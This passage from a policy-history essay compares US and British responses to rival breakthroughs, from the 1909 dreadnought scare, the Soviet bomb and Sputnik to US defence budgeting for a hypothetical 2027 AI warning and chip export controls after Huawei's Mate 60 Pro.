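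Britain had yards and gun works that could start on an order at once, and in March 1910 McKenna expected to have 15 of these ships under construction. Dreadnoughts were also easy to count. Ministers could answer a forecast of 17 with a programme of 20, and any member of Parliament could follow the argument. But the totals looked more certain than they were, because each depended on a guess about building time that few people questioned. Public opinion mattered mainly in July. By then the Opposition, the press and the music halls all wanted more ships, and ordering too few was a greater political risk for the government than ordering too many.

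Britain also still built ships faster than Germany, an advantage its leaders thought they had lost. The Admiralty allowed 28 months from first order to commissioning, while Germany needed at least 36. Britain could therefore have watched a German ship being built for eight months before ordering its own, and still finished at the same time. The ships Britain ordered in December 1909 were due in the same spring as the two German ships whose early contracts had started the scare.

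Without the second four, Britain would have had 16 Dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 against Germany's ten. That lead was comfortable against Germany alone but left little margin under a standard that also counted a third navy. The extra ships remained in the fleet, so they were not wasted as a mobilization is when no war follows. 1914-1918-online counts 45 British Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction when war came in 1914, against 26 German ones.

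## The Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik: two American responses, 1949 to 1961

The United States learned twice in eight years that the Soviet Union had matched or overtaken it in a technology where Americans thought they were well ahead. On 29 August 1949 the Soviets tested an atomic bomb, and on 4 October 1957 they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Washington confirmed the bomb test within 25 days but took another year to pay for rearmament, and by then it was fighting a war in Korea. Within a year of Sputnik it set up two agencies and a national education programme, although the president considered the alarm exaggerated.

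### How the Air Force found the test

In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic tests. An interim system was working by the spring of 1949. It included weather aircraft with filters that caught radioactive dust. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, one of these aircraft picked up debris on 3 September while flying from Japan to Alaska. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all the others. The earlier false alarms don't seem to have made anyone take alerts less seriously, probably because checking one took only some flights and laboratory work.

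On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) still listed innocent explanations, including a volcano and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Washington alerted the British, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence. British aircraft found more debris north of Scotland. The Navy found traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, and a private laboratory, Tracerlab, analysed the filters. By 19 September Air Force scientists had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. The next day a panel of experts, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, endorsed their analysis.

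President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September, telling Americans that his government had always expected other nations to develop the bomb (Truman, 1949, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). The news startled the Soviet government, which had kept the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect one. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, writes that Truman's defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe that the explosion was an accident at a Soviet laboratory.

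### Why analysts expected the bomb in 1953

On 20 September, the day the panel endorsed the finding, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces this forecast back to October 1946, when the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible, so more analysis had made the forecast less accurate.

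American analysts judged Soviet progress towards a bomb mainly by estimating the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the richest ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of metal. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the report. The analysts calculated that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a programme of that size, and inferred that the programme was going badly. In fact the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals.

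In 1909 the Admiralty overlooked bottlenecks that were slowing German shipyards. The CIA made the opposite mistake, assuming that a bottleneck still held the Soviets back when they had already overcome it. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been off by just a few months. This was true only if he counted from the earliest possible date instead of the most probable one.

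The mistake also affects the date from which to measure the delay. Washington accepted the news less than three weeks after the air sample, but if the calcium reports were the first credible evidence, acceptance took more than two and a half years.

### More bombs and a bigger bomb

Truman made his first decision on 19 October, 46 days after the air sample, when he approved a $319 million expansion of the plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs. The military had asked for the expansion in May, before the Soviet test. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years*, news of the test arrived too late to play a significant role in the decision. Truman released $30 million for preliminary studies and put off asking Congress for more until January.

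Whether to respond to the test by developing a hydrogen bomb was a more difficult decision. Scientists thought a fusion weapon could be a hundred or more times as powerful as the existing bombs, but nobody knew whether it would work. Oppenheimer was among those who advised against a crash programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted research to begin at once. Truman referred the question to Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. On 31 January 1950 they recommended only finding out whether the bomb was feasible, and Truman announced the same day that work would go ahead. That was 150 days after the air sample, about as long as the British cabinet had taken over its first four battleships. The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952.

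### NSC-68, a plan without a price

On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb work, Truman ordered a review of American policy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, led the review group. It wrote NSC-68, a paper for the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, the group's military members began with optimistic assumptions that fitted the existing budget, and dropped them when Nitze's staff objected.

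NSC 68 warned that the Soviets could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to devastate Britain and hit parts of North America. It recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength but did not estimate the cost. Its drafters privately thought the military budget should rise from $13 billion a year to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

Johnson had spent a year cutting the defence budget. At a briefing on 22 March he shouted at his colleagues, refused to hear the conclusions and ended the meeting after fourteen minutes. He endorsed the paper two weeks later, once the Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries had supported it. Truman received it on 7 April but wouldn't approve it without knowing the cost, so he sent it back for estimates.

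The estimates were slow to arrive. An interdepartmental committee met on 2 May and aimed to have rough figures by August, and Johnson planned to decide in mid-November what the country could afford. The president's economic advisers thought it could afford much more without seriously threatening living standards. The Budget Bureau, which had persuaded Truman to cap military spending, objected to the paper itself. Its staff pointed out that the United States was still ahead in nuclear weapons, at sea and in strategic air power, and argued that the paper neglected the poverty and nationalism that were helping communism grow.

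The administration made small concessions that spring. Johnson asked Congress for another $350 million for aircraft and anti-submarine work, and reportedly told associates that his economy programme was dead. But on 4 May Truman told reporters that next year's defence budget would be smaller than the current one, and on 1 June Johnson issued new ceilings still below the previous year's requests. Eight months after announcing the Soviet test, the government had acknowledged the danger and drafted a response, but it still planned to spend less.

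### What Korea did to the budget

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Truman committed American forces within a week and sent Congress his first request for extra money on 24 July, 29 days after the invasion. All the sums below are for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 1950.

| Date | Request or law | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 1950 | Original request | $13.1 billion |
| 24 July 1950 | First supplement | $10.5 billion |
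| 4 August 1950 | Second supplement | $1.2 billion |
| 1 December 1950 | Third supplement | $16.8 billion |
| 6 January 1951 | Total after Truman signs the third supplement | $43.0 billion |

The total is higher than the sum of the requests because Congress had enlarged the original budget. Truman signed the first two supplements on 27 September, more than a year after the air sample but only 94 days after the invasion. By January Congress had appropriated more than three times what he had requested a year earlier.

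Part of the money went to the fighting in Korea, and the rest paid for a general build-up against the Soviet Union of the kind Nitze's group had recommended. The $43 billion fell within the range the group had discussed privately. The president and his advisers adopted a revised version of the group's report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68/4* (1950), only in mid-December, two weeks after he had sent Congress the largest of the three requests. By then, Chinese armies had entered the war.

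Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would ever have happened "had not the Russians been stupid enough" to instigate the attack. The dates support him, although a smaller increase was probably coming anyway, since a Senate subcommittee had recommended about $15.6 billion just before the invasion. The armed services' plans were also modest at first. On 3 July the Joint Chiefs agreed on a target of 770,000 soldiers by 1954, but by late September they wanted 1,263,000 by the following June.

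### Sputnik and a calm president

American officials had much better warning of Sputnik. In May 1955 the National Security Council warned that whoever launched the first satellite would gain prestige. Later that year the United States and then the Soviet Union announced plans to launch one. In a March 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence services judged that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. In August the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the type of rocket that then carried Sputnik into orbit.

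Eisenhower, now president, had accepted the risk that the Soviets would launch a satellite first. He had kept the American satellite, Vanguard, separate from the military missile programme, partly so that it would not delay the missiles. He also wanted a precedent for flying over other countries in space, because the United States was planning spy satellites. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told him that the Soviets had unintentionally done America a good turn by setting that precedent. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

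Eisenhower had other reasons for confidence that he couldn't share without revealing the U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956. To the public, his calm could look like complacency. Anyone with a short-wave radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, and a rocket that could lift a satellite could presumably reach an American city. A much heavier Sputnik followed on 3 November 1957 with a dog on board. On 6 December the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite ended in an explosion on the launch pad, in front of the press. By then Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was holding hearings on how the country had fallen behind.

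The main replies came quickly, but they were small beside the Korean sums.

| Reply | Date | Days after Sputnik | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defence request, mainly for missiles and bomber bases | 7 January 1958 | 95 | about $1.3 billion |
| First American satellite, Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 119 | from existing programmes |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 7 February 1958 | 126 | about $520 million at first |
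| Law creating NASA, the civilian space agency | 29 July 1958 | 298 | about $330 million in its first year |
| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 | about $1 billion over four years |

Most of these responses built on existing work or organizations. The Army had flown a rocket nearly able to launch a satellite in September 1956, so it needed only 84 days to put Explorer in orbit once the Defense Department told it to prepare. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with some 8,000 employees. ARPA was a new Pentagon office meant to stop the services from competing over space projects, and it soon gave up many of those projects to NASA.

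The education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to get a general bill through Congress, largely because of disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. Sputnik let them present a narrower bill as a defence measure.

The largest proposal came in November 1957, when the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, recommended spending about $44 billion over several years on missiles, bomber protection and fallout shelters. Nitze helped write its report, and its argument resembled NSC-68's. Eisenhower adopted only a few of its recommendations. Total defence spending rose from about $45 billion in the 1957 fiscal year to about $48 billion in 1960.

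### The missile gap

Alarm over the satellite turned into alarm over missiles. Within months of Sputnik, U.S. intelligence services estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 ICBMs in the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned to have by then. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

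The analysts were estimating what Soviet industry could produce, as Captain Slade had done with German shipyards in 1908, and they had little evidence of what it was actually producing. The U-2 could photograph only part of the country on each flight, so its failure to find missile bases did not prove that there were none. The forecasts came down slowly. In August 1960 the CIA expected about 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which was building most of America's long-range missiles, expected about 200, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

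Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first film capsule recovered from a Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In September 1961 the intelligence services cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. Even that was probably too high, because the only operational ICBM base had four launch pads. The first Soviet ICBMs were huge and slow to fuel, so the Soviets had decided not to build many and to wait for a better design.

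The United States had meanwhile built a large lead. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, publicly listed dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles on six Polaris submarines and more than 600 heavy bombers. Some of these programmes predated the missile-gap alarm. Eisenhower had given ICBMs top priority in 1955, and the Navy had started Polaris before Sputnik. But the alarm brought Polaris forward by about three years and sped up the deployment of medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, where they were exposed to attack. The missiles in Turkey became a liability in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

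The build-up also outlasted the evidence for it. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that he saw no missile gap, and the White House hastily disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19 and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, the next American ICBM. The submarines were hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they had lasting value, as the dreadnoughts of 1909 did. It is much less clear that the country needed the 1,000 Minuteman missiles it eventually deployed.

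Something similar had happened after the 1949 test, when analysts who had underestimated Soviet science by nearly four years began to overestimate it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the American Northwest. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

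### Why the pace differed

Public visibility explains some of the difference. Sputnik was news for months, and Eisenhower could hardly have obtained a space agency and an education act so quickly if Congress had not been worried. Publicity seems to have been enough to secure a few billion dollars in 1958. But the Soviet bomb was front-page news too, and in 1950, less than four months after announcing it, Truman sent Congress a defence budget nearly 10% smaller than the year before.

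Having a plan ready made more difference to speed. Truman approved the expansion of bomb production within weeks because his officials had already worked out its cost and purpose. The Army launched Explorer quickly because it already had the rocket. NSC-68 left out the programmes and their prices, so it is a poor example of a plan waiting for money. Even if Truman had been persuaded in April 1950, he would have had little to send to Congress.

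Only the Korean War explains the size of the rearmament. The Gaither report is a useful comparison. The man who had led the work on NSC-68 helped write it, and it made much the same case to another president who cared about balanced budgets. It arrived at the height of the Sputnik alarm, but the country was not at war, and Eisenhower rejected most of it. The two presidents also differed in other ways. Eisenhower knew more about war than his critics did, and he was already spending more than three times what Truman had planned to spend on defense before Korea.

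The Korean War silenced opponents of spending and gave leaders new evidence about Soviet intentions. Air samples could prove that Stalin had a bomb, but not what he would do with it. In July 1950 General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that communism was now willing to use arms to gain its ends, which he called a fundamental change.

Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade. If so, the Soviet Union was acting on the new balance of power while Washington waited for cost estimates. Hurried spending was also expensive. Time's *Background For War* reports Lyndon Johnson's complaint to the Senate that price rises while Congress was appropriating the money in 1950 had cut the number of aircraft it would buy by 750. The year's budget was supposed to pay for 5,300.

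## How the US defence budget delays a reply

In 1961 Robert McNamara introduced a system at the Defense Department for working out the programmes and costs that NSC-68 lacked. The department has called it Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) since 2003. The system makes a hasty, uncosted reply to a rival less likely, but it is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), work on each year's budget typically begins more than two years before the department expects to spend the money.

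### From strategy to money

The under secretary for policy leads the planning phase. His staff use the president's national security strategy, and the military strategies that follow from it, to write guidance on what the services should invest in and what they can give up.

In the programming phase, each service and defence agency turns this guidance into a five-year plan for forces, staff and money. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a panel that Congress set up to study the system, found that the services and agencies spend at least a year on these plans. The Pentagon's office of cost analysts reviews the plans, and the deputy secretary of defense makes the final choices. The total is fixed, so anyone who wants to add a programme has to find something else to cut.

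The comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, leads the budgeting phase. His staff check the prices for the first year of the plan and whether the services could spend the money in time. The request goes to the White House budget office in December and is due in Congress on the first Monday in February. Congress then has eight months to pass a defence appropriations act before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. (A separate authorization act sets policy but provides no money.)

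In the execution phase, the services sign contracts and spend money. Officials review spending during the year and can move some funds to unplanned needs.

In practice the phases overlap. The commission found that the services typically draft their plans before the guidance they are meant to follow is final. With the backing of the department's leaders, and sometimes of the White House budget office, officials can also change the request until the last days before it goes to Congress. A determined defence secretary could insert an AI programme in December, but after February would normally have to wait for the next year's request.

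### What a continuing resolution stops

When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, often the previous year's. A new programme has no previous year's spending to continue, and the law also explicitly forbids starting one. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the stopgap for fiscal 2027, agencies may not use the stopgap's funds for activities that lacked money and authority in the 2026 acts. The ban prevents agencies from committing Congress to programmes it has not yet voted on.

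Every stopgap since fiscal 2010 has also barred the Defense Department from starting production of new items or producing existing ones faster, according to *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress can grant exceptions, known as anomalies, but often refuses. In the summer of 2026 the White House asked for several. The Senate allowed one for shipbuilding but rejected $1 billion for a new class of battleship and money for several munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Senate’s CR Has Ship Construction Exemption, Forgoes White House’s Battleship, Munitions Requests*. The United States had been at war with Iran that year, so even wartime demand for munitions did not guarantee an exception.

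Stopgaps have become normal. According to GAO, the department went without one in only four of the last 49 fiscal years. From 2011 to 2025 it operated under them for an average of about four months a year. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a lower share, with 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 beginning under a stopgap or a shutdown. GAO may be including years when a stopgap covered only part of the department. By either count, fiscal 2019 was the last year that began with full funding.

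Fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, followed by a stopgap and a second, shorter lapse for parts of the government. The president signed the last of the department's full-year funding on 3 February 2026, 125 days late. For fiscal 2027 Congress passed another stopgap rather than full-year funding. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it became law four weeks before the fiscal year began and runs to 11 December. On 17 November 2026 Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* judged that the midterm elections had raised the risk of a full-year stopgap.

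GAO surveyed 74 weapons and equipment programmes about the effects of continuing resolutions, the stopgap budgets that generally bar new programmes. It found that 36 had suffered delays, while 33 reported little or no effect. The sample was not representative, and these programmes already existed. A response to a rival's breakthrough is more likely to be new, and so to fall under the ban. The commission found that some services apply the strictest definition of "new" and others do not, so a service willing to call its AI project an extension of an old one might be able to start it months earlier.

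### A warning on 1 March 2027

Suppose strong evidence of a rival's AI advance reaches Washington on 1 March 2027, and the president believes it and chooses a response the same day. The fiscal 2028 budget request is due by law on 1 February, so it would normally be in Congress already. The first ordinary request that could include the response is for fiscal 2029, which officials would send in February 2028. The money would become available on 1 October 2028, 19 months after the warning. A three-month stopgap funding bill would delay a new programme until 1 January 2029, 22 months after the warning.

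One way to judge the delay is by how far AI might advance in the meantime. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates by UK AISI and the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Over 19 months these rates give

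2^(19/4) = 2^4.75, or about 27 times

2^(19/7) = 2^2.71, or about 6.6 times

At the faster rate, a model that could do a day's work in March 2027 would have successors that could do more than five weeks' work by the time the money arrived. At the slower rate, they could do about a week and a half's work.

The delay can be shorter than 19 months. Congress can add money to the fiscal 2028 bill before passing it, and the president can amend a request he has already sent. In either case, the new money could arrive on 1 October 2027 if Congress passed the bill on time.

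| Money becomes available | Months after the warning | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027, added to the fiscal 2028 bill | 7 | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 January 2028, the same after a three-month stopgap | 10 | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 October 2028, ordinary fiscal 2029 budget | 19 | 27 times | 6.6 times |
| 1 January 2029, the same after a three-month stopgap | 22 | 45 times | 8.8 times |

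These multiples are rough because the underlying measurements are uncertain. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would give about 90-fold growth in 19 months. In March, METR published a correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that limit. Extending the trend to late 2028 assumes it will continue well beyond what METR can now measure.

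METR's figure suggests how outdated a plan written in March 2027 could be by the time anyone can pay for it, but it does not measure military power. Its tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may help a programmer but be useless to a missile crew. Armed forces also need computers, trained people and weapons that can use the software. And 27-fold growth does not mean that the rival's lead has grown 27-fold, because American models would be improving too.

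### Faster ways to find money

The Department of Defense can move money that Congress has already appropriated, a process called reprogramming. Managers can make small changes on their own, but the department needs approval from the congressional defence committees to start a programme or buy more of a major weapon. Moving money between accounts also requires transfer authority, which Congress grants each year up to a ceiling. The ceiling for fiscal 2023 was $6 billion, in a budget of more than $800 billion. The law limits these transfers to higher-priority needs arising from "unforeseen military requirements", and excludes anything Congress has refused to fund.

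In March 2019 the department used this power to move $1 billion, mostly from Army personnel accounts, towards a fence on the Mexican border. House committees objected, but the department went ahead because it regarded their approval as a custom, not a legal requirement. A federal appeals court later held that the need for a fence was not unforeseen, since the president had been asking for one for years. The Supreme Court let the work continue while the case went on. The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for officials who have warned about a rival's AI for years to call that danger unforeseen.

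In 2004 Congress gave the defence secretary rapid acquisition authority, the power to waive procurement laws when a lack of equipment had led to combat deaths. A warning alone was not enough. The aim was to award a contract within 15 days, but the authority came with no dedicated funding and covered at most $100 million of purchases a year. Congress has since raised the limit and widened the grounds, for instance to cover some cyberattacks.

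Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation, an extra spending law, at any time of year and for any amount. In 1950 Truman signed the first supplemental appropriations for the Korean War 65 days after asking for money. Congress can act faster when both parties want the money. In 2022 President Biden signed a $40 billion package for Ukraine and its neighbours 23 days after asking for $33 billion. But his October 2023 request for Ukraine, Israel and other purposes took six months.

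A more recent request, which the White House made in June 2026, was still unresolved in mid-November. It was for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Defense Department. Most of it was for the war with Iran, but CSIS notes that it also covered drones, satellites and advanced computing. Democrats opposed the war and questioned the need for more defence money. A regular supplement needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a request based on an AI warning that only one party believed would probably meet the same difficulty.

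Congress usually gives the department one year to commit operating funds, two for research and three for procurement. In July 2025 it used reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, to add about $157 billion for defence that officials can commit until 2029. Judging by the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the stopgap's ban on new starts covers only money that the stopgap itself provides. Money left over from earlier laws could therefore pay for a new project during a stopgap, as long as the project fitted the purposes of those laws.

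This route is probably the fastest for the March 2027 example, since the money would need no further vote. It works only if Congress has already provided the money for a broad enough purpose. The White House sought more such money for fiscal 2027, requesting $350 billion through reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that $46 billion of this was for government-owned AI infrastructure. The budget resolutions in both chambers allowed only $60 billion for all defence purposes, so the AI item alone would have taken more than three-quarters of that.

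Other agencies already have longer-lasting funds. The commission, drawing on research by RAND, found that stopgaps hardly affect NASA, because most of its money lasts two years and it can pay for contracts ahead of time. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons can also work almost normally during a stopgap, because most of its operating money has no expiry date.

### What the reform commission wanted

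In a two-year study, the Commission on PPBE Reform interviewed more than 400 people. One of their most consistent complaints was that the defence department could not react quickly to new threats or technologies. A defence official told the commission that the time needed to approve and distribute money gave American adversaries an advantage in innovation.

It made 28 recommendations. The first was to replace PPBE with a simpler system that would merge programming and budgeting, so that each service submitted one plan instead of two. Leaders would settle their guidance by February of the year before the request goes to Congress. For the fiscal 2029 budget, that would be February 2027, a month before the warning in the example. The earlier deadline could therefore make warnings more likely to arrive too late, though better analysis throughout the year might reduce that risk.

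Its proposals for spending money already appropriated would help more in the example:

- The department could carry over 5% of its operating funds into a second year.
- Managers could move larger sums without asking Congress, and eventually a small percentage of a whole appropriation.
- Under a stopgap, the department could start selected new programmes if they were in the president's request and the relevant House and Senate committees had approved them.

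The last of these would have removed the three extra months from the example if the committees had finished their work, but the other 19 months would have remained.

By late 2026 the government had adopted little that would shorten the calendar. The department wrote plans to carry out 13 recommendations from the commission's interim report. The full-year funding law for 2025 loosened the limits on new starts for that year only, and the stopgap for fiscal 2027 restored the usual ban. In January 2026 GAO still described PPBE as the process governing the department's spending plans. The larger changes of 2025 were to purchasing. In August 2025 the department began to abolish its slow system for approving military requirements, and in November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a single executive would manage each group of related programmes and could make trade-offs among them. These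 changes could save time before a programme reaches the budget and after the money arrives.

### The case for a slow budget

The commission wanted to keep much of what makes PPBE slow. Reviews let people who disagree speak, and make leaders compare multi-year costs before committing to them. The department also has to explain its request to Congress in detail and publishes most of the unclassified material, which lets lawmakers question a programme before it starts and helps companies plan for what the government will buy.

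Funding that is approved faster has tended to get less scrutiny. About 70% of the $350 billion request would have gone to accounts managed by the defence secretary's office. CSIS found little public information on what the money would pay for, which gave the office flexibility but limited what Congress could check. House Republicans criticized the plan even though their party controlled the White House, and the House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated".

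A slow budget can also keep a country from acting on a false alarm, but only if better evidence arrives in time. In 1908 a delay of 19 months would have helped Britain, because the Admiralty had Germany's official completion dates for the two disputed ships within that time. The same delay after Sputnik would have helped far less, because American intelligence took nearly four years to abandon its belief in a missile gap. Evidence about a rival's AI might improve within weeks if the rival releases a model that outsiders can test, but it might not improve for years if the rival keeps the model secret.

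None of this justifies the delay from stopgaps. PPBE review takes months but produces analysis, whereas a stopgap holds up programmes that the department has already reviewed. Stopgaps also waste money and staff time. Officials at a Texas base told GAO that a maintenance contract estimated at $579,000 rose to $1,445,000 after a stopgap delayed it, and staff on the F-35 fighter programme estimated that their financial managers spend a fifth of their time adjusting budgets to stopgaps.

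### Is money really the bottleneck?

The department sometimes has more money than it can use quickly. In the summer of 2026, a year after Congress passed the $157 billion, senators complained that some of it remained uncommitted. Breaking Defense's *How the new stopgap funding bill affects the Defense Department* reported that some reconciliation funds might face automatic cuts if the department did not spend them by October. GAO found that after a late budget, contracting offices and suppliers can struggle to finish the work before the year ends. But the uncommitted money does not necessarily show that the department could not use it quickly, because officials have until 2029 to commit it and may have planned to spread it out.

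The trucks that protected American troops from roadside bombs in Iraq are a clearer case. Marine commanders asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the department's top priority, and in July he asked Congress to let him shift about $1.2 billion to buy more. About 1,500 were in the war zone by the end of the year. It took 27 months for a leader to insist on the trucks and less than eight more to build and deliver them, partly because several companies could build them at once.

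The department has adopted AI quickly when a senior official insisted. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work ordered a team, called Project Maven, to use machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Analysts were using its first software by December. The project was small and narrow, and it did not need a new weapon or thousands of retrained soldiers.

The department's first response to an AI warning is likely to be limited less by money than by its ability to choose, test and use the technology. Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for testing a rival's model or buying access to American ones, and the department could find that much by reprogramming. But a response on the scale of the $46 billion AI infrastructure request would be nearly eight times the 2023 transfer ceiling, so the department would need a new law to pay for it, unless private companies,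 which don't have to wait for an appropriation, had already built what it needed.

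## Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and the revision of US export controls, 2022 to January 2025

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods or technology may go to certain countries, firms or uses. They cost the Treasury very little, so a president can use them against a rival without waiting for Congress to approve funds. US officials had been working on tighter controls since at least March 2023. On 29 August the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor more advanced than US controls were supposed to let Chinese factories make. Washington issued the tighter controls seven weeks later, which looked like a fast response to the phone, but most of the measures responding to Huawei came afterwards.

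### The chip and the controls

A chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Smaller transistors use less power, and more of them fit on a chip. The industry names each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with lower numbers for newer generations. The names no longer match the size of any particular part, so "7-nanometre" is partly a marketing term.

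Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A factory without them can still make 7-nanometre chips on older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, but this adds steps and defects. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, was making 7-nanometre chips this way by 2018.

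Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of processors, manufactured it without EUV machines. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published in October 2023, cites industry sources who thought that about half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, against 76% for TSMC in 2017. If a silicon wafer costs $10,000 and holds 550 phone processors, each working one costs

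10,000 / (550 × 0.50) = about $36 at SMIC's yield

10,000 / (550 × 0.76) = about $24 at TSMC's

A difference of $12 matters little in an expensive phone.

The phone mattered because earlier controls had nearly driven Huawei out of the phone business. In August 2020 the Trump administration barred companies anywhere from selling chips made with US technology to Huawei without a licence. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year. The new phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, had a built-in 5G modem, which put the company back in the market for 5G phones. The main danger to the United States is that a factory that can make this processor can also make chips for AI and for the Chinese army.

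The United States had already tried to stop SMIC in December 2020, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled items. The department said it would normally refuse licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or below. Very little equipment met that description, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its machines from one generation of chips to the next. Exporters pointed this out in their applications, and officials who followed the wording often had to approve them.

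The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making its own. Selling a few types of machine to any buyer in China required a licence. American companies also could not supply other equipment, parts or expert help to a factory they knew was making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly 16 nanometres or below. According to CSIS, officials hoped that without spare parts and maintenance, SMIC's best production lines would decline to a standard older than 14 nanometres.

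The controls' weak point was that they depended on what the seller knew about a machine's intended use. A supplier could often ship a machine to SMIC without a licence if it believed the machine was for making 28-nanometre chips, even though the same machine could help make 7-nanometre ones.

### The warning of July 2022

Anyone who followed the industry had evidence of SMIC's progress more than a year before the Mate 60 Pro appeared. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, examined the processor of a Bitcoin-mining computer. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes the processor as the most advanced SMIC product the company had seen. TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022) covered the finding on 21 July, and Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*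 added that the chips had been shipping for a year. The trade journalist Peter Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected SMIC's advance.

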